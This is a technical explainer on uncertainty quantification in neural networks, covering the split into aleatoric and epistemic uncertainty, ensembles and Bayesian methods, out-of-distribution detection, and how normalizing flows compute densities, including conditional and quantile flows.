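# Uncertainty in neural networks from normalizing-flow density models

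## Kinds of uncertainty and the usual ways to estimate them

A neural network that classifies images or forecasts a quantity usually returns probabilities rather than just an answer. Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that studies how reliable those probabilities are and finds the inputs on which they are meaningless. The usual tools are Bayesian neural networks and ensembles of networks. Another is a normalizing flow, a network that gives the exact probability density of any point. Practitioners use uncertainty estimates to decide when a system should refer a case to a person and which examples to label next. Some alignment researchers also want them to find where a concept that a network has learned stops being valid, because a system that searches hard for whatever scores highest on the concept can end up far from every example that defined it.

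A network trained to read handwritten digits might return a probability of 0.5 each for 4 and 9 when given a scrawl halfway between them. This is a good answer because the image is ambiguous. Careful human readers would split the same way, and another million training digits would not help. Given a photograph of a shoe, the same network must still divide a total probability of one among the ten digits. This uncertainty should be attributed to the network rather than the image, because nothing in training constrained its output on shoes. Adding an eleventh output and training on a few thousand labelled shoes would resolve it.

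In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) added deliberately ambiguous digits to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and tested the trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The entropy of a network's output, which measures how evenly it spreads its probabilities, separated clear digits from ambiguous ones. On clothing, the entropy could be low, high or anything in between, and it could differ for the same picture between networks trained on the same data. Anyone who used an entropy threshold to filter out clothing would therefore reject good digits and still accept some images of shoes.

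The doubt about the scrawl is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even if the true distribution is known. The doubt about the shoe is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the learner's lack of knowledge and which more data could reduce. Total uncertainty combines the two and is the whole spread of the predictive distribution (the probabilities a model gives to the possible outcomes for one input). According to *JUCAL* (2026), somebody who knew the exact probability of each label for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several labels were still possible. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to treat the shoe as a very ambiguous digit. The probability of a label given an image is the joint probability of the two divided by the probability of the image. If the process that produces digits never produces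 a shoe, that divisor is zero and the label probability is undefined.

### Splitting the entropy

The standard way to put numbers on the two kinds needs several predictions for the same input. Suppose M models, the members, each give a distribution $p_m$ over the labels, and let $\bar p$ be their average. The entropy of a distribution is $H[p] = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which is 0 bits for a certainty and 1 bit for a fair coin. Then

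$$H[\bar p] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m] + I .$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members represents the aleatoric part, since it measures the uncertainty within each member's own prediction. The remainder $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much one would learn about the label, on average, by being told which member is right. It is zero when the members agree exactly and grows as their predictions differ more, so it represents the epistemic part.

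With two members and two possible labels, 4 and 9, the arithmetic is short.

| Probability of "4" from each member | Total (bits) | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Two ensemble members that both predict 0.5 have the same average prediction as two that predict 0.99 and 0.01, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases. In the first case, all of it is aleatoric. In the second, about 0.92 bits are epistemic, because the two predictions are each nearly certain but contradict each other.

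In the row with 0.99 twice, the formula returns almost no uncertainty of either kind, even if the image is a shoe and both members happen to classify it as a 4. Mutual information measures disagreement between members, so it is a good proxy for epistemic uncertainty only when that uncertainty makes the members disagree.

### Three ways to get members that disagree

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The designer chooses a distribution called the prior before looking at the data. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the settings that fit the training data, which gives the posterior. To predict, one draws many settings from the posterior, runs the input through each and averages the answers. These draws are the members in the formula above. Nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly, so it has to be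 approximated. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution, the Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the trained weights, and Monte Carlo methods collect samples by moving through the space of weights. In 2021 Mukhoti and colleagues criticized such methods because they failed to scale, gave poor uncertainties or needed sampling that took a lot of computation. The methods have improved somewhat since. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) compared methods on small photographs in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* and found that a Laplace approximation came close to an ensemble of networks at flagging unfamiliar images.

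Monte Carlo dropout saves computation in training by using one network instead of several. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on at prediction time. Each pass then uses a different random subset of units, so thirty passes give thirty slightly different answers, which go into the entropy formula as if they came from thirty ensemble members. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining, which probably explains much of the method's popularity. However, each prediction takes thirty passes instead of one. The members are also subsets of a single network, so they probably share most of its mistakes. In the comparison by Hofman and colleagues, dropout came last of the three methods on every set of unfamiliar images.

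A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017, consists of several copies of the same network trained from different random starting weights. Disagreement between their predictions indicates uncertainty. The networks agree near the training data because they have all fit the same examples, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. An ensemble of five requires five training runs, five sets of weights in memory and five passes per input. The method does not define a distribution over weights, though many authors interpret the members as rough samples from a posterior.

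*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) analyzes ensembles of linear models with more weights than data points. Training changes the weights only in directions that the data constrain, so each member keeps its random initial values in all other directions. The variance between members at a new point is therefore $\alpha^2$ times a geometric factor, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the random initial values and the factor measures how much of the point lies in the unconstrained directions. The exact Bayesian variance is the same factor times $\tau^2$, where $\tau$ is the scale of the prior. The ensemble thus correctly identifies where uncertainty is higher, but the size of its uncertainty is off by $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, and engineers choose $\alpha$ to make training run smoothly. Ensembles of 256 such models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. Deep networks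 are not linear, so the result may carry over only loosely, but it gives a reason to trust an ensemble's ranking of inputs more than the absolute value of its scores.

### Checking an uncertainty estimate

We can check total uncertainty directly by testing whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all images for which a calibrated model gives its top digit a probability of 0.8, about 80% should show that digit. If a trained classifier is poorly calibrated, a common fix is temperature scaling, which divides its raw outputs by a single number fitted on held-out data. A calibrated model can still be useless. For example, a network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 for every image is perfectly calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of each digit. The check also uses only held-out digits, so it doesn't test whether the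 model's probabilities are reliable for other images, such as shoes.

Epistemic uncertainty has no such check, because no dataset includes its true value for each input. Researchers therefore test it indirectly, through detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are drawn from a different distribution than the training data. They train a network on one dataset, then check whether its uncertainty scores are higher on images from elsewhere than on test images from the same dataset. The usual metric is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one. For example, suppose a network trained on digits gives three digits scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two shoes scores of 0.5 and 0.9. The shoe scores higher in five of the six digit-shoe pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives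 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and doubling them all leaves it unchanged, so a high value does not show that the scores are calibrated or where to set the threshold for detecting OOD inputs.

*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, describes OOD detection as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty estimates. Its results also show that how well methods compare depends heavily on the task. With networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, deep ensembles clearly beat a single network at flagging very different images, but the single network was highly competitive at abstaining on the inputs it was most likely to get wrong.

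The proxy has at least three faults, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) emphasize two of them in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. One is that uncertainty about the label differs from uncertainty about where the input came from. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane "dog" with full confidence if the airplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. Conversely, many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so networks are rightly unsure which one to name, even though the photographs are familiar. Scores based on a network's outputs separated these busy photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones on average.

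Their other argument is that epistemic uncertainty goes to zero as familiar data accumulate, because the posterior over the weights narrows, even though unfamiliar inputs can still appear. To illustrate this, they put a Bayesian last layer on a trained network and had it classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. The more training data they used, the worse the layer became at detecting other things, until it did little better than an ordinary network. The argument holds where familiar data eventually determine every weight, as they plausibly do for one linear layer, but in other cases some uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs remains no matter how much familiar data is added.

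The third fault is that a good result may not reflect epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues in which aleatoric and epistemic estimates from a wide range of methods had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatoric estimates detected OOD inputs about as well as the epistemic ones. Recent papers have become careful about this. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which breaks mutual information down into a share for each class, presents its OOD results only as a comparison between scores on the shifts studied and warns that none of these scores is universally reliable.

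### Whether the split makes sense

Since 2024 several papers have argued that the problem is the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself, rather than how each is measured. Kirchhof and colleagues count seven schools of thought on what the two terms mean and use a toy problem to show that they contradict each other. Suppose the data leave only two hypotheses, that the label is certainly 0 or that it is certainly 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement, but close to its minimum if it is defined by how many models remain plausible, because the data have eliminated all but two. If it is defined by the density of the training data, it can't be determined without knowing how much data lay near the input. The members at 0.99 and 0.01 in the table are nearly this case, so using 0.92 bits as their epistemic uncertainty assumes the disagreement definition.

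Aleatoric uncertainty is no better defined than epistemic uncertainty, because what counts as irreducible depends on the model and on what the observer knows. A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve will leave some error however much data one collects. That error is irreducible within the class of straight lines, but switching to a curve can reduce it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can resolve what a simpler one treats as noise, by tracking more of the underlying process. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to most people but largely predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state.

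Another criticism is that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many different quantities. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have defined epistemic uncertainty using densities, information and variances, as if these were the same thing. They also point out that the mutual information term is only the model's own estimate of how much entropy would fall given unlimited data, though it is often treated as the actual fall. In simple simulations with few data points, this estimate was badly off. They propose starting from a decision and a loss function instead. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, which is variance under squared error and entropy under logarithmic loss. The reducible part is the expected drop in that loss as data arrive from a specified source.

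Young proves that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, and its usual definition, the uncertainty that more training data would remove, cannot both be right. Suppose there are two types of input, A and B, and a hidden fair coin. Labels for type A are random and unrelated to the coin, while the label for type B always equals the coin. If all the training data are of type A, the label of a type B input has one bit of uncertainty. All of it is mutual information, since anyone who knew the coin would know the label, so the measure counts it as purely epistemic. But no amount of type A data reduces it, so under the definition it is not epistemic at all. A single type B example removes it completely. A similar problem remains when the training data include a few type B examples. In a version with noisy labels, where a small fraction of the data is of type B, the number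 of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to that fraction. Young proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove.

Defenders of the distinction mostly answer that it works once its frame of reference is specified. The coin-toss paper itself holds that the two kinds are unambiguous within a given model of analysis. Kirchhof and colleagues concede that the terms remain useful for purposes such as choosing what to label next, provided authors state which definition they mean. Hofman and colleagues keep the distinction and choose the formula to suit the task. In their scheme, any sensible loss function yields its own version of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and logarithmic loss yields the entropy formula. Zero-one loss counts only whether the top label is right, so epistemic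 uncertainty is zero when two ensemble members give the same label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, because both favour that label. The zero-one version beat mutual information for choosing images to label but did worse at OOD detection. With an ensemble trained on one set of photographs and tested on street-view house numbers, it reached an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.872 for mutual information.

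This answer seems good enough for practical work, though it concedes more than its proponents tend to admit. Young observes that "reducible in principle, by some data" is weaker than the definition software relies on, and that in the two-type example, a system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data will collect it forever. The division is usable once the input features, the class of models and the source of new data are fixed. Until then, nobody can decide what to do next from a number labelled "epistemic".

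### What a density adds

The two-type example is also hard on ensembles. Young trained groups of eight small networks on a noisy version of it, in which the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) throughout. Early in training the ensembles reported 0.231. After training 3,000 times as long they reported 0.00035. The best prediction for a B, when the coin is unknown, is 0.5, and every well-trained network arrives at it. The result is the first row of the table, two members at 0.5, and the formula files the whole of it under aleatoric. (This applies to networks trained across many such problems. An ensemble trained once on one dataset is nearer to the linear case, where the random start sets the scale.)

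An explicit density model estimates how much training data lay near a given input, without needing an ensemble. In the two-type example, the training density at B is zero however large the dataset grows, so a density score flags B, where the ensembles converged to a confident-looking 0.5. Adding examples near a point raises the density there, just as it should lower epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues saw this in 2021 when they fitted one Gaussian per class to a network's internal features. As they enlarged the training set, the density of the digits rose, while the entropy of the network's output stayed roughly the same. Their method needed one network and one pass per input. A normalizing flow can replace the Gaussians and fit far more complicated shapes. However, the density of the inputs contains no information about the labels, so it would flag B even if the coin were lying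 face up on the table.

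## How a normalizing flow computes a density

A normalizing flow starts from a base distribution that is easy to write down, usually a standard Gaussian, and uses an invertible function to reshape it into the distribution of the data. Each data point corresponds to exactly one base point. The density at the data point is the base distribution's density at that base point, corrected for how much the function stretches or squeezes space nearby.

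### The change-of-variables formula

Let $u$ be a random number with density $p_0$, and let $x = g(u)$ for some smooth, increasing function $g$. The probability that $u$ lies in a tiny interval of length $du$ is $p_0(u)\,du$. Whenever it does, $x$ lies in a matching interval of length $dx$, so the two intervals contain the same probability:

$$p(x)\,dx = p_0(u)\,du .$$

Write $f$ for the inverse of $g$, so that $u = f(x)$. Dividing by $dx$ gives

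$$p(x) = p_0(f(x))\,|f'(x)| .$$

The absolute value makes the formula work for decreasing functions too.

If $u$ is standard normal and $x = e^u$, then $f(x) = \ln x$ and $f'(x) = 1/x$. At $x = e \approx 2.718$, $u = 1$ and the Gaussian density is 0.242, so the density of $x$ is 0.242/2.718 = 0.089. At $x = 1/e \approx 0.368$, $u = -1$ and the Gaussian density is again 0.242, so the density of $x$ is 0.242/0.368 = 0.658. Dividing probability by length over a short interval gives about the same densities. About 0.0048 of the probability lies between $u = 0.99$ and $u = 1.01$, which the exponential maps to an interval of length 0.054. The same probability around $u = -1$ maps to an interval of length 0.0074.

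The base density peaks at $u = 0$, which corresponds to $x = 1$, but the density of $x$ peaks at $x = 1/e$. The ranking of points by density therefore depends on the coordinates, which is a problem when low density is used as a sign that a point is unfamiliar.

With $D$ numbers instead of one, the derivative becomes the Jacobian $J_f(x)$, a $D \times D$ matrix that contains the derivative of every output of $f$ with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $f$ changes the volume of a tiny box around $x$. In logarithms,

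$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(f(x)) + \log |\det J_f(x)| .$$

A flow chains many simple invertible layers. Their Jacobian determinants multiply, so the log-determinants add. The chain and its inverse are both continuous, so the flow cannot split the base distribution into separate pieces, which limits the shapes it can fit.

### Keeping the determinant cheap

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. The Jacobian of an arbitrary function on such images has 151 million entries, and computing its determinant by standard methods takes about a trillion operations. But if every entry above the diagonal is zero, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. Most flow designs make the Jacobian triangular in this way without making the function too simple.

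RealNVP, which Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio introduced in 2016, computes a density using coupling layers that together map data to the base distribution.

1. Split the input $x$ into two halves, $x_a$ and $x_b$.
2. Copy the first half unchanged: $z_a = x_a$.
3. Feed $x_a$ to an ordinary neural network, which outputs a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$ for each number in $x_b$.
4. Shift and rescale the second half: $z_b = (x_b - t)\,e^{-s}$.
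5. Add up the log-scales. The log-determinant of the layer is $-\sum s$.

To go back from base to data, the layer does the following.

1. Copy the first half: $x_a = z_a$.
2. Feed it to the same network. The input is the same as before, so $t$ and $s$ are too.
3. Undo the rescaling and the shift: $x_b = z_b\,e^{s} + t$.

Nobody ever has to invert the neural network, so it can be as complicated as the designer likes. Suppose $x = (1, 5)$ and the network returns $t = 1$ and $s = \ln 2$ when its input is 1. The layer outputs $z = (1, (5-1)/2) = (1, 2)$, and the inverse gives back $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The Jacobian is

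$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ \partial z_b / \partial x_a & 1/2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant 1/2. The lower-left entry depends on the slope of the network and could be anything, but it has no effect on the determinant. If this were the only layer, the density at (1, 5) would be half the Gaussian density at (1, 2), or 0.0065. A single layer leaves half the numbers untouched, so RealNVP alternates which half it changes.

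Autoregressive flows go further and transform every number using all the numbers before it. *Generative Models* (2026) derives them from a basic fact of probability: for any fixed order, a joint density is the product of the density of each number given the earlier ones. A masked autoregressive flow, which Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray proposed in 2017, computes

$$z_i = \bigl(x_i - \mu_i(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\bigr)\,e^{-\alpha_i(x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})} .$$

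No output depends on a later input, so the Jacobian is triangular and the log-determinant is $-\sum \alpha_i$. Masks inside the network block the connections from later inputs, so it can compute every $\mu_i$ and $\alpha_i$ in one pass. Sampling is slow because the flow must compute $x_1$ before $x_2$, and so on. The flow still suits uncertainty estimation, which mostly needs densities of given points and few samples. An inverse autoregressive flow samples quickly but is slow to compute the density of a given point.

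With one such layer, each $x_i$ is a shifted and rescaled Gaussian given the earlier numbers, so its conditional distribution can't have two peaks. Stacking layers in alternating orders removes this limit. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *STARFlow* that three or more such layers can approximate any continuous density. With two layers, every number except the last follows an infinite mixture of Gaussians. The result shows that suitable functions exist, but training may not find them.

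Spline flows, introduced by Durkan and colleagues in 2019, make each layer more flexible. They replace the straight line $(x_i - \mu_i)\,e^{-\alpha_i}$ with a rising curve made of several pieces, and the network outputs where the pieces join and how steep the curve is at each join. Each piece is a ratio of two quadratics, so inverting it means solving a quadratic equation. The slopes of the curves are the diagonal entries of the Jacobian. Even one spline layer can turn a density with one peak into a density with two. Spline layers work in both coupling and autoregressive flows.

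### Training, and the density where there are no data

Flows learn by maximum likelihood, which means that training adjusts the weights to raise the average log-likelihood of the training examples. With a Gaussian base, the loss for one example is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x)\rVert^2 - \log|\det J_f(x)| .$$

*Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the first term pulls the data towards the centre of the Gaussian and the second stops the flow from collapsing them onto one point. In one dimension, with $f(x) = (x-m)/s$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}((x-m)/s)^2 + \ln s$. Minimizing the first term alone would make $s$ enormous and send every output towards zero. With both terms, the average loss is lowest when $m$ is the mean of the data and $s$ is their standard deviation.

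A flow redistributes the probability of the base distribution, so its density always integrates to one, and a higher density in one place leaves less probability for the rest. Suppose a line is divided into ten bins of width 1, with half the training points in bin 3 and half in bin 4. A model that starts with a density of 0.1 everywhere has an average log-likelihood of $\ln 0.1 = -2.30$. The highest possible average is $-0.69$, which requires a density of 0.5 in each of the two occupied bins. The density in the other eight bins then falls to zero, even though training included no negative examples. A digit classifier has no such constraint across images, because its outputs sum to one separately for each image.

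The constraint does not determine how the leftover probability is distributed, though. Suppose the model keeps 1% of its probability outside the two occupied bins. It could spread that 1% evenly over the eight empty bins, at a density of 0.00125, or concentrate it in a strip of width 0.001, at a density of 10, about twenty times the density it assigns to the real data. Every arrangement lowers the average log-likelihood of the training data by the same amount, about 0.01, so the architecture, the base distribution, the random starting weights and the optimizer determine which one the model learns.

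In high dimensions, a region can have a far higher density than the data and still contain almost no probability. On a line this would take a narrow spike, which looks contrived, but high-dimensional volumes shrink very quickly. In 12,288 dimensions, shortening the sides of a cube by 10% shrinks its volume by a factor of about $10^{562}$. Requiring the density to integrate to one therefore limits how much probability lies away from the data, which is a much weaker guarantee than low density at every unfamiliar point.

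Flow densities are often called exact because the formula returns the model's own density without approximation, but the model can still be wrong about the data. In *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) showed this in a very simple case by fitting a Gaussian to samples from a standard Gaussian. Once the test points outnumbered the training points, a statistical test rejected the fit, because a finite sample never gives exactly the right mean and width.

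The likelihood can also grow without limit if the data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, because a flexible flow can keep concentrating probability on that surface. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training is unstable for this reason when the images contain too little noise. Flow builders therefore add random noise to the training images, so the flow learns the density of the noisy images instead of the original ones.

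### How other generative models handle likelihood

A variational autoencoder generates data by drawing a hidden code and decoding it with some randomness. The density of an image is an integral over every code that could have produced it, which takes too much computation to evaluate. A second network, the encoder, estimates which codes are plausible, which gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The gap between the bound and the true value is usually unknown and can differ between inputs, so a low bound may reflect a poor estimate by the encoder instead of a low density.

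Diffusion models learn to remove noise from data step by step. Flow matching is closely related, and *Normalizing Flow Maps* (Ruscio, Hitge et al., 2026) gives the usual method. Each training example pairs a data point $x_0$ with a random noise point $x_1$ and mixes them as $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, where $t$ is a time between 0 and 1. A network $v(x_t, t)$ is then trained with squared error to predict the direction $x_1 - x_0$. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the learned directions back to $t = 0$, which amounts to solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE).

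The ODE defines an invertible map, so the result is a kind of normalizing flow in continuous time, but its training never evaluates a density. Recovering one afterwards means following the path from $x_0$ to its noise point $x_1$ and adding up the local expansion along the way:

$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_{\text{noise}}(x_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot v(x_t, t)\, dt .$$

Computing a density with a continuous flow requires many network evaluations. The divergence $\nabla \cdot v$ also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, so in practice people estimate it with random vectors, which adds noise to the result. A coupling or masked autoregressive flow computes the density in one pass and doesn't need this estimate.

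Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of Gaussians, also have an exact density and are much simpler than flows, but their number of parameters grows quadratically with dimension. Badaracco and colleagues give this number for $K$ Gaussians in $D$ dimensions as $K(1 + D + D(D+1)/2) - 1$. Ten Gaussians have 59 parameters in two dimensions but nearly three million in 768, a common size for a network's internal features. Complex data also tend to need more Gaussians as the dimension rises. Mixtures are still a strong choice in low dimensions, where they have few enough parameters to make calculating the uncertainty of the fit practical.

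### Flows as image generators today

Flows led density estimation for several years. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, says that researchers turned away from them around 2022 because diffusion and autoregressive models often produced better images. The revival began in December 2024 with TarFlow, which Zhai and colleagues built at Apple. TarFlow is a stack of masked autoregressive flows that cuts an image into patches and uses a Transformer, the architecture behind language models, to compute the shifts and scales.

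On ImageNet photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, TarFlow reached 2.99 bits per dimension, compared with 3.20 for the best earlier model and 3.69 for the best earlier flow in the comparison. Bits per dimension is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of values in the image, so lower is better. The same training setup did not yield usable images, because sampling failed numerically with only the tiny noise that is standard for likelihood tests. The models that produced good images were trained with Gaussian noise more than twenty times as large.

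The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) defines it as a comparison of the mean and covariance of features from generated and real images, with lower values better. FID measures only the quality of the images a model generates, so it provides almost no evidence about the densities the model assigns far from the data. Zhai and colleagues tested TarFlow on small ImageNet images and got an FID of 5.7. The FID rose to 20.4 when they switched to coupling layers and to 51.0 when they removed the scaling and kept only the shifts.

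TarFlow's successors mostly changed the data the flow is fitted to. STARFlow (Gu and colleagues) models the compressed codes of an autoencoder instead of pixels. iTARFlow (Chen and colleagues) returns to pixels, trains at many noise levels and then removes the noise in steps. SRC-Flow (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) takes features from a pretrained vision network and compresses each patch from 768 numbers to 32 before fitting a flow. The table gives the FID on ImageNet at two resolutions.

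| Model | What the flow models | 256 pixels | 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TarFlow, as retrained by Gu and colleagues | Noisy pixels | 5.56 | – |
| STARFlow | Noisy autoencoder codes | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| iTARFlow | Noisy pixels | 3.32 | – |
| SRC-Flow | Noisy compressed features | 1.65 | 2.07 |
| Best diffusion model in the SRC-Flow comparison | – | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Flows have therefore closed most of the gap but have not caught up. Their figures also depend heavily on guidance, a sampling method that exaggerates the features of the requested class. Without it, SRC-Flow's FID at 256 pixels was 8.40, while the best diffusion model in the comparison had 1.51. Guidance changes the samples but not the density the flow computes for a given point, so the unguided figure is more relevant to uncertainty. The setting that gives the best likelihood can also differ from the one that gives the best pictures.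 Jiang and colleagues found the best likelihood per dimension when they compressed each patch to 8 or 16 numbers, but the best guided pictures at 32.

Flows are also used beyond still images. *STARFlow2* (2026) combines a flow with a language model, and *NF-VLA* (2026) trains one to control robots and refines candidate actions using their density.

None of the flows in the table gives the exact density of a clean image. STARFlow and SRC-Flow give densities for codes or features, and their decoders are not invertible. TarFlow and iTARFlow model pixels, but with noise added. When Ruscio and colleagues trained an iTARFlow on clean images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the FID worsened from 6.55 to 40.83. Their own method trains one invertible network to map noise to images at every noise level, including zero. One version kept the exact density of clean images and reached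 an FID of 4.59 on ImageNet at 64 pixels, slightly better than the 4.89 of an iTARFlow of about the same size. They also report that they could not reproduce a published TarFlow FID of 2.90 at that resolution.

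## Flows that model the spread of possible outcomes

A flow fitted to images gives the density of an image. Prediction needs the density of an outcome $y$, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, given an input $x$, such as the weather forecast. A conditional flow provides this by letting its transformation depend on $x$. For each $x$, an invertible function $f$ maps the outcome to the base distribution, and the change-of-variables formula gives

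$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p_0(f(y; x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f(y; x)}{\partial y} \right| .$$

The determinant contains only derivatives with respect to $y$. The flow doesn't need to be invertible in $x$, so $x$ can be a photograph even when $y$ is a single number. In a RealNVP coupling layer, the network that outputs the shift and log-scale takes $x$ as input along with the unchanged half of $y$. Training raises the average of $\log p(y \mid x)$ over the observed pairs.

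If $y$ is a single number and the flow only shifts and rescales, then $y = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)u$, where $u$ is standard normal. The simplest conditional flow is therefore the usual regression network that outputs a mean and a variance. Stacking more such layers adds nothing, because a chain of shifts and rescalings is equivalent to a single shift and rescaling. To produce a non-Gaussian distribution, a flow on a single number needs a nonlinear transformation, such as a spline.

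Suppose that, for some input, the outcome is equally likely to be near +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1.01. The best single Gaussian matches both, so its most probable value is 0, an outcome that almost never occurs. Its density is 0.40 there and 0.24 at +1 and −1, where the true density is about 2. Its average log-likelihood is −1.42, compared with 0.19 for the true distribution.

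A flow can come close to the true shape by sending the lower half of the base distribution to the peak at −1 and the upper half to the peak at +1. The function is continuous, so it must cross the gap, and it leaves some probability there. If its slope in the gap is 100, the density at 0 is 0.40/100 = 0.004 and the whole gap holds less than 1% of the probability. A mixture density network, which here would output the weights, means and variances of two Gaussians, would fit this example even better, but a flow doesn't require anyone to choose the number of peaks in advance.

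### Quantile flows

Maximum likelihood is not the only way to train a conditional flow. Si, Bishop and Kuleshov (2021), in *Autoregressive Quantile Flows for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, proposed a loss that needs no Jacobian determinant. With one outcome and a base distribution that is uniform between 0 and 1, a flow is the same thing as a quantile function $Q$, where $Q(0.9)$ is the value that 90% of outcomes fall below. They score a predicted quantile $q$ at level $\alpha$ against the observed $y$ with the check score:

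$$L_\alpha(y, q) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q, \\ (1-\alpha)\,(q - y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$ and $q = 5$, an outcome of 7 gives a loss of 1.8 and an outcome of 3 gives a loss of 0.2. The loss is nine times larger when $q$ is too low than when it is too high by the same amount, so the average loss is smallest when 10% of outcomes lie above $q$. Each training step draws levels $\alpha$ at random, so training fits all the quantiles together. Averaged over levels, the loss is equivalent to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the observed value, integrated over all values. When the outcome consists of several numbers, the method adds up one such loss for each number, conditioned on the earlier ones.

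Si and colleagues tested the method on a simple curve with three kinds of noise. Lower CRPS is better. The last column shows the score of the true distribution.

| Noise | Quantile flow | Gaussian network | Mixture density network | True distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.586 | 0.600 | 0.610 | 0.581 |
| Beta (skewed) | 0.460 | 0.547 | 0.493 | 0.443 |
| Poisson (counts) | 0.965 | 1.027 | 1.059 | 0.898 |

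The Gaussian network should match the flow on Gaussian noise, so the gap of 0.014 in that row probably reflects differences in training. The gap on skewed noise is six times as large, which suggests that the flow's flexible shape helps there.

On four small real datasets, the quantile flow did better on average than the other methods. On the yacht data, its CRPS was 0.275, compared with 0.443 for a Gaussian network and 0.282 for a mixture density network. The gains over Gaussian outputs were smaller on two larger tasks. In forecasts of hourly electricity use by 321 customers, the quantile flow had a check score of 88.0, compared with 89.2 for a model with Gaussian outputs, but its root-mean-square error was slightly worse (0.723 against 0.692). It did better on 32% of the individual series, worse on 30% and roughly the same on the rest. In predicting the edges of boxes around objects in photographs,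 it had a CRPS of 8.59, compared with 8.89 for a Gaussian output. With dropout left on at prediction time, the scores were 7.99 and 8.73. Si and colleagues describe the flow as a model of aleatoric uncertainty and use dropout to model epistemic uncertainty.

A flow trained with the quantile loss can describe the spread of outcomes well and still give useless densities. On small images of digits, a masked autoregressive flow reached a log-likelihood of −45 when trained by maximum likelihood and −6,187 when trained with the quantile loss. But the flow trained with the quantile loss produced more realistic digits. A classifier distinguished its samples from real ones 78% of the time, compared with 98% for the flow trained by maximum likelihood.

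### Prediction regions from the base distribution

People who use forecasts often want a region that contains the outcome with a stated probability, and a flow with a Gaussian base gives one with little extra computation. In two dimensions, the probability that a standard Gaussian point lies within distance $r$ of the centre is $1 - e^{-r^2/2}$, which equals 0.95 when $r^2 = 5.99$. The flow maps the disc of this radius to a region of possible outcomes for the given $x$. Because the flow only redistributes probability, this region has the same 95% probability as the disc, whatever its shape. In $k$ dimensions, the squared radius is the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom.

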